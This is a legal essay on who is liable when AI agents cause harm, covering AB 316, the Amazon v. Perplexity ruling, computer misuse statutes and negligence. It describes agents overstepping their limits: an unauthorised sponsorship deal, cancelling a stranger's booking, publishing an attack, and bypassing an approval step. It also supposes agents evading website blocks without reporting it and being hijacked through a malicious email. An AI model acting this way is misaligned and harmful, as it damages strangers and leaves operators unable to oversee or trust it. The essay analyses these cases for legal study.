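California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) became law in October 2025 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), the section applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that the plaintiff blames for the harm, so it covers hobbyists as well as companies. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

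Under the section, a defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The state senate added clarifications about defences and evidence in September 2025, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

AB 316 abolishes a defence but does not make anyone liable, so a claimant has just as much to prove as before. The duty comes from an older provision of the Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites in its analysis. That provision makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

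Suppose a Californian installs every update and requires her agent to get her approval before it sends messages, makes payments or deletes files. Through a flaw that nobody knew about, the agent bypasses the approval step and deletes a stranger's files. She can't defend herself by saying that the agent did it on its own, but she can argue that she took ordinary care and that nobody could have foreseen the flaw. If the jury agrees, the stranger loses the case, as they would have before AB 316.

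The argument AB 316 bans is close to those it permits. Evidence that an agent behaved unpredictably helps to show that the harm was unforeseeable, but courts will have to decide when a defendant is using that evidence to make the autonomy defence in another form. The statute's reference to the fault of any other "person or entity" probably also stops a defendant from asking the jury to assign part of the blame to the software. An operator can still blame an intruder under AB 316, because an agent that follows an intruder's orders hasn't acted autonomously in the relevant sense. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the statute, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail". It is simple, but its effect is limited because it mostly removes an argument that had already failed for Air Canada.

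### Who chose the means: the Davos sponsorship

Yao divides blame between an operator and a developer by asking whether the user or the system chose the step that caused the damage. The Taskforce and AB 316 offer no method for dividing it.

Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, the human controls each step, and ordinary product liability law applies. In collaborative planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps. With a personal agent, the human usually sets the goal and the agent picks the means, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a new goal the user never endorsed. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the job to do something else, for which the employer is not vicariously liable.

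The main example of the second kind is a deal that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

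To classify the deal, Yao would have a court put four questions to the agent's log:

- **Did the human set an overall goal?** Heyneman did: access to Davos.
- **Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful one?** They seem to, since sponsorship is a way of getting in.
- **Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?** It could evidently send messages and negotiate. Whether its permissions extended to spending commitments depends on its settings.
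- **Did it cross a high-risk line, such as a legal commitment, without confirmation?** It did.

The first two answers imply that the sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. It would have been drift only if the agent had started pursuing something other than Davos. The fourth answer implies that the agent should have stopped to ask. Yao therefore places liability mainly on whoever let the agent make such commitments without spending caps or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts or pay.

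This result seems sensible for Heyneman, who lost the money himself, but it is harder to accept when the loser is a stranger. The contractor comparison relieves the user of liability, so Yao has to move it to the "developer or deployer" to avoid leaving the victim with nothing. For a commercial product, that is a company. But an OpenClaw operator typically chooses the model, connects the accounts and decides whether commands need approval, so by Yao's own reasoning, much of the deployer's share could come back to the operator.

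Logs raise a similar difficulty. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a party that controlled the logging and can't produce proper records. That makes sense for a company, but a hobbyist keeps her own logs and may lose them by accident.

Yao also divides the MJ Rathbun episode into stages. The operator set a lawful goal of fixing bugs and blogging about it. The agent began to drift when it turned a rejection into a personal attack, then took a legal risk by publishing without review. Under Yao's framework, the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. Both factors concern the operator's own carelessness, which would also matter under the tool model. Yao acknowledges that the framework has not been tested on real court decisions.

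### Objections from two directions

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, think it is a mistake to compare software to human workers. Agency law controls human agents through the threat of dismissal, lawsuits and lost pay, which can't deter a program. They also warn that the more courts talk about software as an actor in its own right, the easier it becomes for companies to argue, as Air Canada did, that the software is to blame. They want the companies that build agents to take responsibility for them as products.

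Desai and Riedl are fairly optimistic about technical controls. Websites can demand a login and limit how often a program connects, and training makes most commercial models refuse obviously harmful requests. Desai and Riedl concede that OpenClaw can get around some of these barriers through the command line, but cite a study in which malicious users initiated all of the harmful acts. The gym and matplotlib cases weaken that reassurance if the operators' accounts are true, because neither operator seems to have wanted to hurt anyone. Desai and Riedl's proposals also suit commercial services better than an agent someone has assembled at home from free software.

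Other writers think that sometimes nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. The argument is that we normally hold people responsible for what they can control and foresee, so if a machine learns and adapts in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict, neither can fairly be blamed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, add that human and machine contributions often become too entangled to separate. They warn of "moral crumple zones", where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. For injuries, they propose strict liability or no-fault compensation, organised by enterprise or sector, instead of tracing who caused what.

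MJ Rathbun's personality file is an example of that entanglement, because it is unclear who wrote it. But a court may not need to know, because the operator could have read the file at any time and chose to keep running an agent that used it.

The argument about foresight has a similar weakness. An operator can't predict which rule an agent will break, but negligence law usually requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. Aikido's test makes it hard to call the cancellation in the gym case unforeseeable. *Operational Agency* goes further and proposes using the way an AI system operates as evidence that the people behind it were at fault.

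A gap remains where everyone took reasonable care and the agent did something nobody could have expected. The victim goes uncompensated, but so does someone hit by a car whose brakes fail through nobody's fault, unless a strict liability rule applies. Whether strict liability should cover AI agents is a policy question, and calling the problem a responsibility gap doesn't settle it.

### The makers' share

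A liable operator's chance of getting someone else to pay part of the damages depends partly on how general the product is. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that a company offering a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it, while the developer of a narrowly targeted application probably will be liable for the harm it does. On that view, the maker of a model that millions of people use for everything from recipes to programming is among the least likely to be liable. OpenClaw falls between the two cases because it is an application with a broad range of uses.

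The strongest case against a framework's developers would rest on a specific choice they made, such as leaving a known flaw unfixed or letting commands run without approval by default. A claimant could call that default careless. The developers would answer that they documented the setting and the operator could have changed it. A court might well find both the developers and the operator at fault.

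A claim against the model provider would also be hard to prove. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so Shambaugh would first have to establish which model wrote the attack. He would then have to show that its provider had been careless, even though the same model presumably produced no such attacks most of the time.

Open-source software usually comes with a disclaimer, such as the one in the widely used MIT licence, which supplies the program "as is" and disclaims its authors' liability for any damage. An operator who accepts those terms may be unable to recover damages from the authors. The disclaimer doesn't bind strangers harmed by the software, because they never agreed to it. The authors' main protection against strangers is the difficulty of proving negligence against people who gave software away. Desai and Riedl cite work showing that American law has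 been unusually lenient with software makers in general, both in letting them disclaim liability and in not imposing a duty of care.

The disclaimer can still affect who finally pays. If an English court held both the hobbyist and the framework's authors liable for the $4,000 a man lost to messages from her accounts, with three-quarters of the fault hers, he could collect the full amount from her. (It is doubtful that either owed him a duty over purely financial loss.) She could then claim $1,000 from the authors under a 1978 statute on contribution between wrongdoers. The licence would not affect the man's rights, but it may prevent her claim and leave her paying the authors' share as well as her own. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the same warning to businesses that hope to recover from an AI developer.

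### The EU Product Liability Directive

Strict product liability would let victims claim without proving carelessness, but in England it probably doesn't cover an agent that is only software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to "goods", and the Taskforce thought pure software is unlikely to qualify. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the point.

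The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May. One of its recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, says that the method of supply makes no difference and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and it can't pay less because an outsider, such as a hijacker who got in through a defect, contributed to the damage.

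The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging no price isn't enough to qualify. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a guide from a privacy professionals' association, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A volunteer project run by a foundation has a good chance of being exempt, but a company that sells a packaged version of the same code does not, and it is liable for defects in the components it includes.

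Someone who builds an agent to sort their private email, or who heavily modifies an agent and keeps it for private use, is safe from this kind of claim. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes people who make a product for their own use, but manufacturers escape liability if they prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive defines both as things that happen in the course of a commercial activity, so a freelancer who builds an agent and runs it for clients might not be safe.

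The directive would do little for the victims in the three cases, even if all three had happened in the EU under the new rules. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally, such as family photographs that an agent deletes. It doesn't cover a lost place on a waitlist, a stolen $4,000 or a shop's lost Saturday sales. Shambaugh could claim only for medically recognised psychological harm, and only from a manufacturer whose product was defective.

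The directive also does not displace claims under national law on other grounds. A victim can still sue an exempt hobbyist for negligence over the same event, but would have to prove what the hobbyist did wrong.

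## Access, authorisation and intent in computer misuse law

A victim who can't recover any money can still go to the police. Bird's agent removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist, and the hobbyist's laptop helped take a shop's website offline. Computer misuse statutes prohibit accessing or interfering with other people's computers without authorisation, and both events look like examples of this. These are criminal laws, so the defendant's state of mind matters too.

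A computer misuse offence has up to four elements: access to a computer or an act done to it, lack of authorisation, a guilty state of mind and, for some offences, resulting damage. The state of mind may apply to one element and not another. For example, a person can intend to access a computer without intending to damage anything on it.

People intend a result when they mean to bring it about, and they know a fact when they are aware of it. They are reckless when they are aware of a risk and take it unreasonably. In American and Australian law, the risk must also be "substantial". Someone who never thought about the risk is at most careless, and carelessness alone is not enough for any of the offences below.

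### The wording of the offences

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The computer must be a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any device connected to the internet.

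Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences of causing damage, meaning any impairment of data, programs or systems. Paragraph (A) applies to a defendant who knowingly sends a program, code or command and "intentionally causes damage without authorization". Paragraph (B) applies to one who intentionally gains access without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Paragraph (C) requires the same intentional access but no particular state of mind about the damage. Paragraphs (B) and (C) don't mention people who exceed their authorised access, so a customer who exceeds the limits of a valid account probably falls outside both.

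In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 applies to a person who does an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer, program or data or is reckless about doing so. Under section 3, causing an act counts as doing it, even if software carries it out.

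Australia's federal computer offences are in its Criminal Code. Section 478.1 covers intentionally causing access to restricted data, or a change to it, while knowing that this is unauthorised. Data is restricted if an access control system, such as a login, limits who can reach it. Section 477.2 covers causing a change to data while knowing that the change is unauthorised and being reckless about whether it will impair the data or access to it. Section 477.3 covers causing an impairment of electronic communication, such as by flooding a website with traffic, while knowing that this is unauthorised. A person causes the access, change or impairment if their conduct substantially contributes to it.

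| Offence | Conduct | State of mind about authorisation | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access that obtains information | Probably knowledge | No damage required |
| US, 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program or command | Probably knowledge | Intent |
| US, 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access | Probably knowledge | Recklessness |
| US, 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access | Probably knowledge | None |
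| UK, section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to gain access | Knowledge | No damage required |
| UK, section 3 | An act in relation to a computer | Knowledge | Intent or recklessness |
| Australia, 478.1 | Intentional access to restricted data, or a change to it | Knowledge | No damage required |
| Australia, 477.2 | Causing a change to data | Knowledge | Recklessness |
| Australia, 477.3 | Impairing communication to or from a computer | Knowledge | Follows from knowing that the impairment is unauthorised |

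The American entries include the word "probably" because the CFAA doesn't state whether defendants must know that they lack authorisation. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed opioids, the Supreme Court required proof that the doctors knew their prescriptions were unauthorised, because the lack of authorisation separated a crime from ordinary medicine. The same reasoning fits computer access well.

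Recklessness can therefore satisfy the mental element for the damage, but not for the lack of authorisation. An operator who merely risked an agent breaking in somewhere has probably committed none of these offences.

### Morris and the program that spread too far

*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the classic case of a program that did more than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, to show how poor security was on the early internet. He sent it from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using connections between computers that accepted each other's users without a password.

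Morris meant the worm to take up little computing time. Before copying itself, it checked whether the target already had a copy. An administrator could have blocked it by faking a "yes", so Morris had it copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Copies piled up, and computers around the country slowed down or crashed. With a friend's help, he sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Cleaning up cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site.

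The statute at that time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused damage or prevented their use. Morris argued that the government had to prove he also intended the damage. The appeals court held that the intent requirement applied only to the access, partly because an earlier version of the statute had repeated the mental element before the damage and Congress had removed the repetition. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

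Congress has since rewritten the offence, and paragraph (C) preserves the rule from *Morris*. The rule matters most for instructed harm. Suppose an operator tells an agent to get into a former employer's server and look around, and the agent deletes a database while there. Because the operator intended the access, they would be guilty even if they did not expect the deletion.

*Morris* is a much weaker precedent for unprompted harm. Morris wanted his program to enter computers he had no right to use, and only the scale surprised him. Bird says he did not want his agent to touch anyone else's booking. A prosecutor who cites *Morris* against an operator like Bird still has to prove that the operator intended the unauthorised access.

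### What counts as authorisation

The leading American case on authorisation is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database for police work, but department policy forbade any other use. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction under the CFAA by six votes to three. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the ruling means that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to see.

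In *Van Buren*, the Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. A technical barrier such as a password can clearly close the gate, but the Court declined to decide whether a written policy or contract can too. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, written before the appeal in that dispute, takes *Van Buren* to mean that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. That goes a little further than the Court did, although the Court's reasoning probably leads to that conclusion.

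Agents are good at finding pages and functions that someone forgot to protect, and American law is unclear about whether using them is authorised. In 2010, Andrew Auernheimer and an associate collected about 114,000 email addresses from AT&T, whose website returned a customer's address to anyone who sent the right serial number. A jury convicted Auernheimer, but in 2014 an appeals court overturned the conviction because the trial had taken place in the wrong state. It never decided whether access to an unprotected page is authorised. The test in *Morris* would be harsher. The court found that Morris had no authorisation partly because he hadn't used the flawed programs for their intended function, and an agent that cancels a stranger's booking isn't using the cancellation button for its intended function either.

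Under English law, authorisation depends more on consent than on technical barriers. In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords considered an American Express employee who was allowed to open the accounts assigned to her but had opened others. It held that permission to use some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. By that standard, a gym member who may cancel their own place has no authority to cancel anyone else's, even if the software does not check.

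The matplotlib case fails on the element of unauthorised access because MJ Rathbun's agent read public pages on GitHub, posted from its own account and published on its own website. This is true whatever wrong the agent did to Shambaugh.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on who gains access to a website when an AI agent visits it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The defendant was a company, but the ruling also determines an individual's legal position.

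In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) describes Comet, a web browser that the AI startup Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers themselves. The browser on the user's computer then requests the next page from Amazon.

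Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this afterwards. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself as an AI agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar Californian statute. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the district court found the case close but issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until trial. In her view, the Assistant entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and Amazon's permission was the one that counted.

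Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists five things that a company suing under this part of the CFAA must prove: the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, obtained information, obtained it from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The outcome of the Ninth Circuit appeal depended entirely on the word "accessed".

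Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has visited the shop. It added that any intent behind the Assistant's actions belonged to the user, since software has none. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide where to go next. It argued that the Assistant's visits are Perplexity's because the Assistant acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it.

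Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that combined people's social media contacts and, with its users' consent, caused promotional messages to be sent through Facebook. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that the Ninth Circuit held Power's access to be unauthorised once it continued after a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had willingly shared their passwords. But the court in that case had assumed that Power was the one gaining access. Perplexity cited a district court ruling about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users. The Ninth Circuit didn't find that a close match either, because the Assistant does more than collect data.

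The court decided that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Following *Van Buren*, the court defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, so receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not count as access.

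The inference from "a tool" to "the user's tool" is weak. The court itself describes the Assistant as depending on both the user's directions and Perplexity's instructions, so it could be a tool of both. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, with Perplexity then going in. The written ruling relied instead on which computer connects to Amazon's. That test is clear, but it does little to establish who chose the steps the Assistant took.

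At the same hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. EFF, a digital rights group whose description of the technology the court adopted, points out that the court didn't need to answer once it had called the Assistant a tool. That leaves the question of what the individual operator intended.

The court expressed concern that a ruling against Perplexity could make users criminally liable, because the same language in the CFAA governs civil claims and criminal charges. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, everyone who asked the Assistant to shop there might have conspired in the crime or aided it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress wanted to expose ordinary customers to that risk. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

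The court expressly limited its ruling to "access" under the two computer misuse statutes, on the facts in the record. It did not decide whether Perplexity might count as gaining access if it had more control over the Assistant, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to enforce its terms of service against its own users. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court found only that Amazon would probably lose on these claims.

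On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges (Yona, 2026). Amazon complained that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

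*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. The new complaint relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Because the ruling depended heavily on how the servers communicate, new facts on that point could lead to a different result.

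### When the operator's own machine makes the contact

An OpenClaw agent works much like Comet, because the model chooses each step but the operator's own machine sends any request to a website. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the operator is the person who accesses the site, and the model provider is in roughly the same position as Perplexity.

Renting a cloud machine probably makes no difference, since the operator controls it. But when a company runs an agent for its customers on its own servers, the company may be the one that gains access. Cooley and Wilson Sonsini both warn that this risk is greater when the company's servers contact a website directly.

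In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not liable. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers grab scarce seats, and wonders whether Ticketmaster would now have to pursue the brokers instead.

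The judges' reasoning should reassure people who use agents for ordinary shopping. A customer who uses an agent in their own account is looking at their own data, and the judges didn't believe Congress meant to make such customers criminals. But they did not decide whether the customer has authorisation after Amazon bans the agent, and their reasoning doesn't protect someone whose agent gets into another person's account.

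Suppose a woman asks her agent to find her a cheaper seat on a flight, and it discovers that changing a number in a web address opens other passengers' bookings. It opens several. The access is hers because her machine made the requests, but her best defence is that she lacked intent. The crime, if there is one, lies in entering a part of the airline's website that was off limits, and she didn't know that her agent would go there. A prosecutor might argue that *Morris* requires only that she intended to access the website, but she was allowed to do that. She should be acquitted unless the evidence shows that she expected her agent to enter the part that was off limits.

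California's statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to do so. Amazon argued that it doesn't require the defendant to obtain information. The statute might therefore be easier to apply to an agent's operator, but a prosecutor must still prove that the operator acted knowingly. The state's bar on blaming an AI's autonomy doesn't remove that requirement, because it concerns claims by injured plaintiffs.

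An operator's knowledge is harder to determine when only the agent sees a website's warning. In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showing a popup that called it "an unauthorized AI agent". An agent working overnight could read such a message, find a way around the block and report neither to its operator. A company can know things through its employees, but criminal law usually requires an individual defendant's own knowledge. The operator would gain that knowledge only on seeing the warning, for example in the agent's report the next morning.

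### Applying the elements to the gym case

The Melbourne case falls under Australian law, and the state of Victoria has offences similar to the federal ones. The access element is the easiest to establish, because the agent changed data in the booking system and Bird substantially contributed by giving it his account and asking it the question.

The case on the other physical elements is fairly strong too. Bird wasn't entitled to cancel another member's place. He could argue that the waitlist wasn't restricted data, because the software didn't check who was cancelling. The prosecution would answer that members had to log in, and that a login is an access control system even if it has a flaw. I expect most courts to accept that answer, though Bird's argument has some merit.

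The case against Bird fails on his state of mind if his account is true. Section 478.1 requires that he intended the change and knew it was unauthorised. He asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top of the list. Even if a jury took that as an instruction, the agent could have carried it out innocently, such as by asking the gym. Bird learned of the cancellation only afterwards and immediately asked the agent to reverse it, which is good evidence that he hadn't wanted it.

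Section 477.2 is no easier for the prosecution, although it mentions recklessness. Bird had been told that the agent could get around the booking window, so he had some reason to expect it might ignore another rule. That might make him reckless about the effect on other members. But the prosecution would still have to prove he knew the change was unauthorised, and he didn't yet know there would be a change.

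The case on knowledge is stronger for the less harmful act, booking pilates classes too early. If the agent did book classes far in advance, and Bird knew this and kept using it for such bookings, he knew he was getting round a limit. But a prosecution seems very unlikely, and he would have a good defence because the reservations were his own and the software accepted them.

The result would have been different if Bird, then third in line, had replied "do the next two" when the agent reported that the first cancellation had gone through. He would have intended the cancellations and known that he had no right to make them. This would be instructed harm, even though the agent had thought of the method.

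### Applying the elements to the hijacked agent

In the invented case, the intruder committed at least two sets of offences, one by breaking into the hobbyist's agent and another by using her laptop to flood the shop with requests. The flood was plainly unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had bombarded his former employer with emails, an English court held that a server's owner does not consent to messages sent to disrupt the system.

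The hobbyist did not know about the traffic, so she can't have knowingly sent commands or known that anything was unauthorised. Her failure to update the software for five months may have been careless, or even reckless if she had read about the flaws and ignored them. Neither would make her guilty, because each statute requires knowledge that she did not have.

Her difficulty would be practical, because the trail leads to her and the police would start there. Once she has raised the possibility of an intruder, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, but she would be in a much better position if she had logs of the intrusion.

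Guilty people can raise the same defence. In 2003, an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston. He said that someone else had controlled his computer through a hidden program. The prosecution's expert found no trace of one, and Caffrey replied that the program could have deleted itself. An operator who had ordered an attack could now say that the agent chose it or that a malicious email planted it, and either story would be more plausible than Caffrey's. The instructions and transcripts would often settle the matter, if they survive.

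### Leaving the agent running

An operator who learns of the misuse and does nothing is at greater legal risk than Bird or the hobbyist. Bird would have been in this position if he had read the agent's reply, said nothing and left the agent with a standing instruction to improve his place on waitlists, and two days later it had cancelled another member's reservation.

He now knows that the agent cancels strangers' reservations and that it has no right to. It is less clear that he intends the next cancellation. Under Australia's Criminal Code, people intend a result if they are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. English juries may find intent if the result was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. In Aikido's test, two runs in ten ended in a cancellation, so one more run is far from certain to produce another. But if each run carried an independent 20%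 chance, ten more would produce at least one cancellation about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The longer he lets the agent run, the harder it becomes to argue that he merely risked a cancellation rather than intended one.

Another problem for the prosecution is that criminal law usually punishes acts, not failures to act. English law addresses this in *R v Miller* (1983), where the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. He had started the fire by accident, but once he knew about it he had to take reasonable steps to deal with it. An operator who discovers what an agent is doing and can stop it with one command is in a similar position. Australia's Code limits liability for omissions more strictly, and the CFAA requires someone to access a computer. Prosecutors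 in Australia and the United States would do better to point to things the operator did after the discovery, such as renewing the model subscription or giving the agent new tasks.

An operator who knows about one kind of misuse doesn't necessarily know about others. If the agent that had cancelled a reservation went on to read members' medical forms, its operator would have had good reason to expect trouble, but might not have known about this particular misuse. The prosecution would again be able to prove only recklessness about authorisation, when the statutes require knowledge.

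Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact much like people who know it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that defendants must both believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. English courts describe such people as shutting their eyes to the obvious. Australian courts are more cautious and treat a failure to ask as evidence from which a jury may infer actual knowledge.

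An operator meets both American requirements if they suspect that an agent is breaking into accounts and, because of that suspicion, tell it to stop reporting how it gets its results or turn off its logs. An operator who never reads the logs because they are long and dull does not, since laziness isn't a deliberate step to avoid the truth. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent "you respond, dont ask me", which falls between these examples. The instruction kept the operator ignorant, but it reads more like impatience than an attempt to avoid bad news.

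The hobbyist falls on the innocent side of this line because she didn't know what the unread email said and had no suspicion that reading it might confirm. If she had opened it on Saturday and left the laptop on until Monday, its wording would matter a great deal. "Unusual traffic" could describe a large download. If the notice said that her connection was attacking a named shop, she would have known nearly everything the prosecution needs to prove. The prosecution would still have to prove that she did something to cause the attack. In England, *Miller* might supply that element, though she could reply that the intruder created the danger.

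## Reasonable care when the agent acts on its own

An operator who knew too little to be guilty of a computer crime may still be liable for negligence. Negligence law fits harm that nobody prompted, because the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone intended it. The claimant must prove that the operator owed them a duty of care and breached it by falling below the required standard, that the breach caused the harm, that harm of that kind was foreseeable, and that the law compensates that type of loss. Breach is often the easier part to prove against a hobbyist. Many claims would fail because the victim lost only money or a place in a queue, and the law seldom holds a careless stranger liable for such losses.

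Judges will probably have to settle these questions without new legislation. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), disputes over AI are likely to reach the courts long before comprehensive liability rules exist.

Lawyers disagree about how well the old rules apply to software that chooses its own methods. Herbosch (2025), a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that American law can mostly handle it. He blames much of the doubt on "technological exceptionalism", the belief that some technologies are so new that they need new law. Every agent makes mistakes, he argues, and its operator can be expected to know this. Relying on an agent is therefore a decision to take a risk, and courts have long experience of judging whether a risk was reasonable. They look at the operator's decision to rely on the agent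 and ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so they don't need to understand why the model chose a particular step.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view of English law, which it calls a "well-developed flexible common law system" (quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026). It also says that liability for an AI's autonomous acts depends largely on whether acts of that kind were foreseeable. Rossini (2026), however, sees essential gaps in liability in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, especially for the companies that develop models. Herbosch also thinks the law is too lenient with developers, so Herbosch and Rossini disagree less about operators than their headline claims suggest.

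### The duty to a stranger

Herbosch analyses situations in which a duty of care already exists, such as a doctor's towards a patient or a driver's towards a cyclist, and concedes that people who deploy agents don't always have one. The duty comes from the relationship with the victim, and using AI neither creates it nor raises the standard of care. A hobbyist usually has no relationship with the victim, so the duty is the element the victim would find hardest to prove.

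Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care. English law is much the same. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers struggling with a suspect knocked over an elderly passer-by, and the Supreme Court held that they owed her a duty of care, as anyone else would have. The court distinguished causing harm from merely failing to prevent it. An operator who starts an agent, gives it accounts and sets it a goal has acted, so if the agent injured a stranger, the operator could hardly claim merely to have failed to prevent the harm.

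Suppose Bird's agent had removed a stranger from a hospital's waiting list instead of a gym's, and the stranger's illness had got worse during the delay. The stranger would have a good argument that Bird owed them a duty of care, but the argument is weak when the only harm is a lost pilates class.

### How careful a hobbyist has to be

The standard of care is that of a reasonable person, and an operator's inexperience doesn't lower it. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay near a neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire by itself. He said he would chance it, and made a chimney through the stack as a precaution. The hay caught fire anyway and the cottages burned. The court rejected his argument that he had acted to the best of his own judgment. An operator whose precaution is to add a line to the personality file telling the agent to behave may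 also fall short of the standard, even if they believe that is enough.

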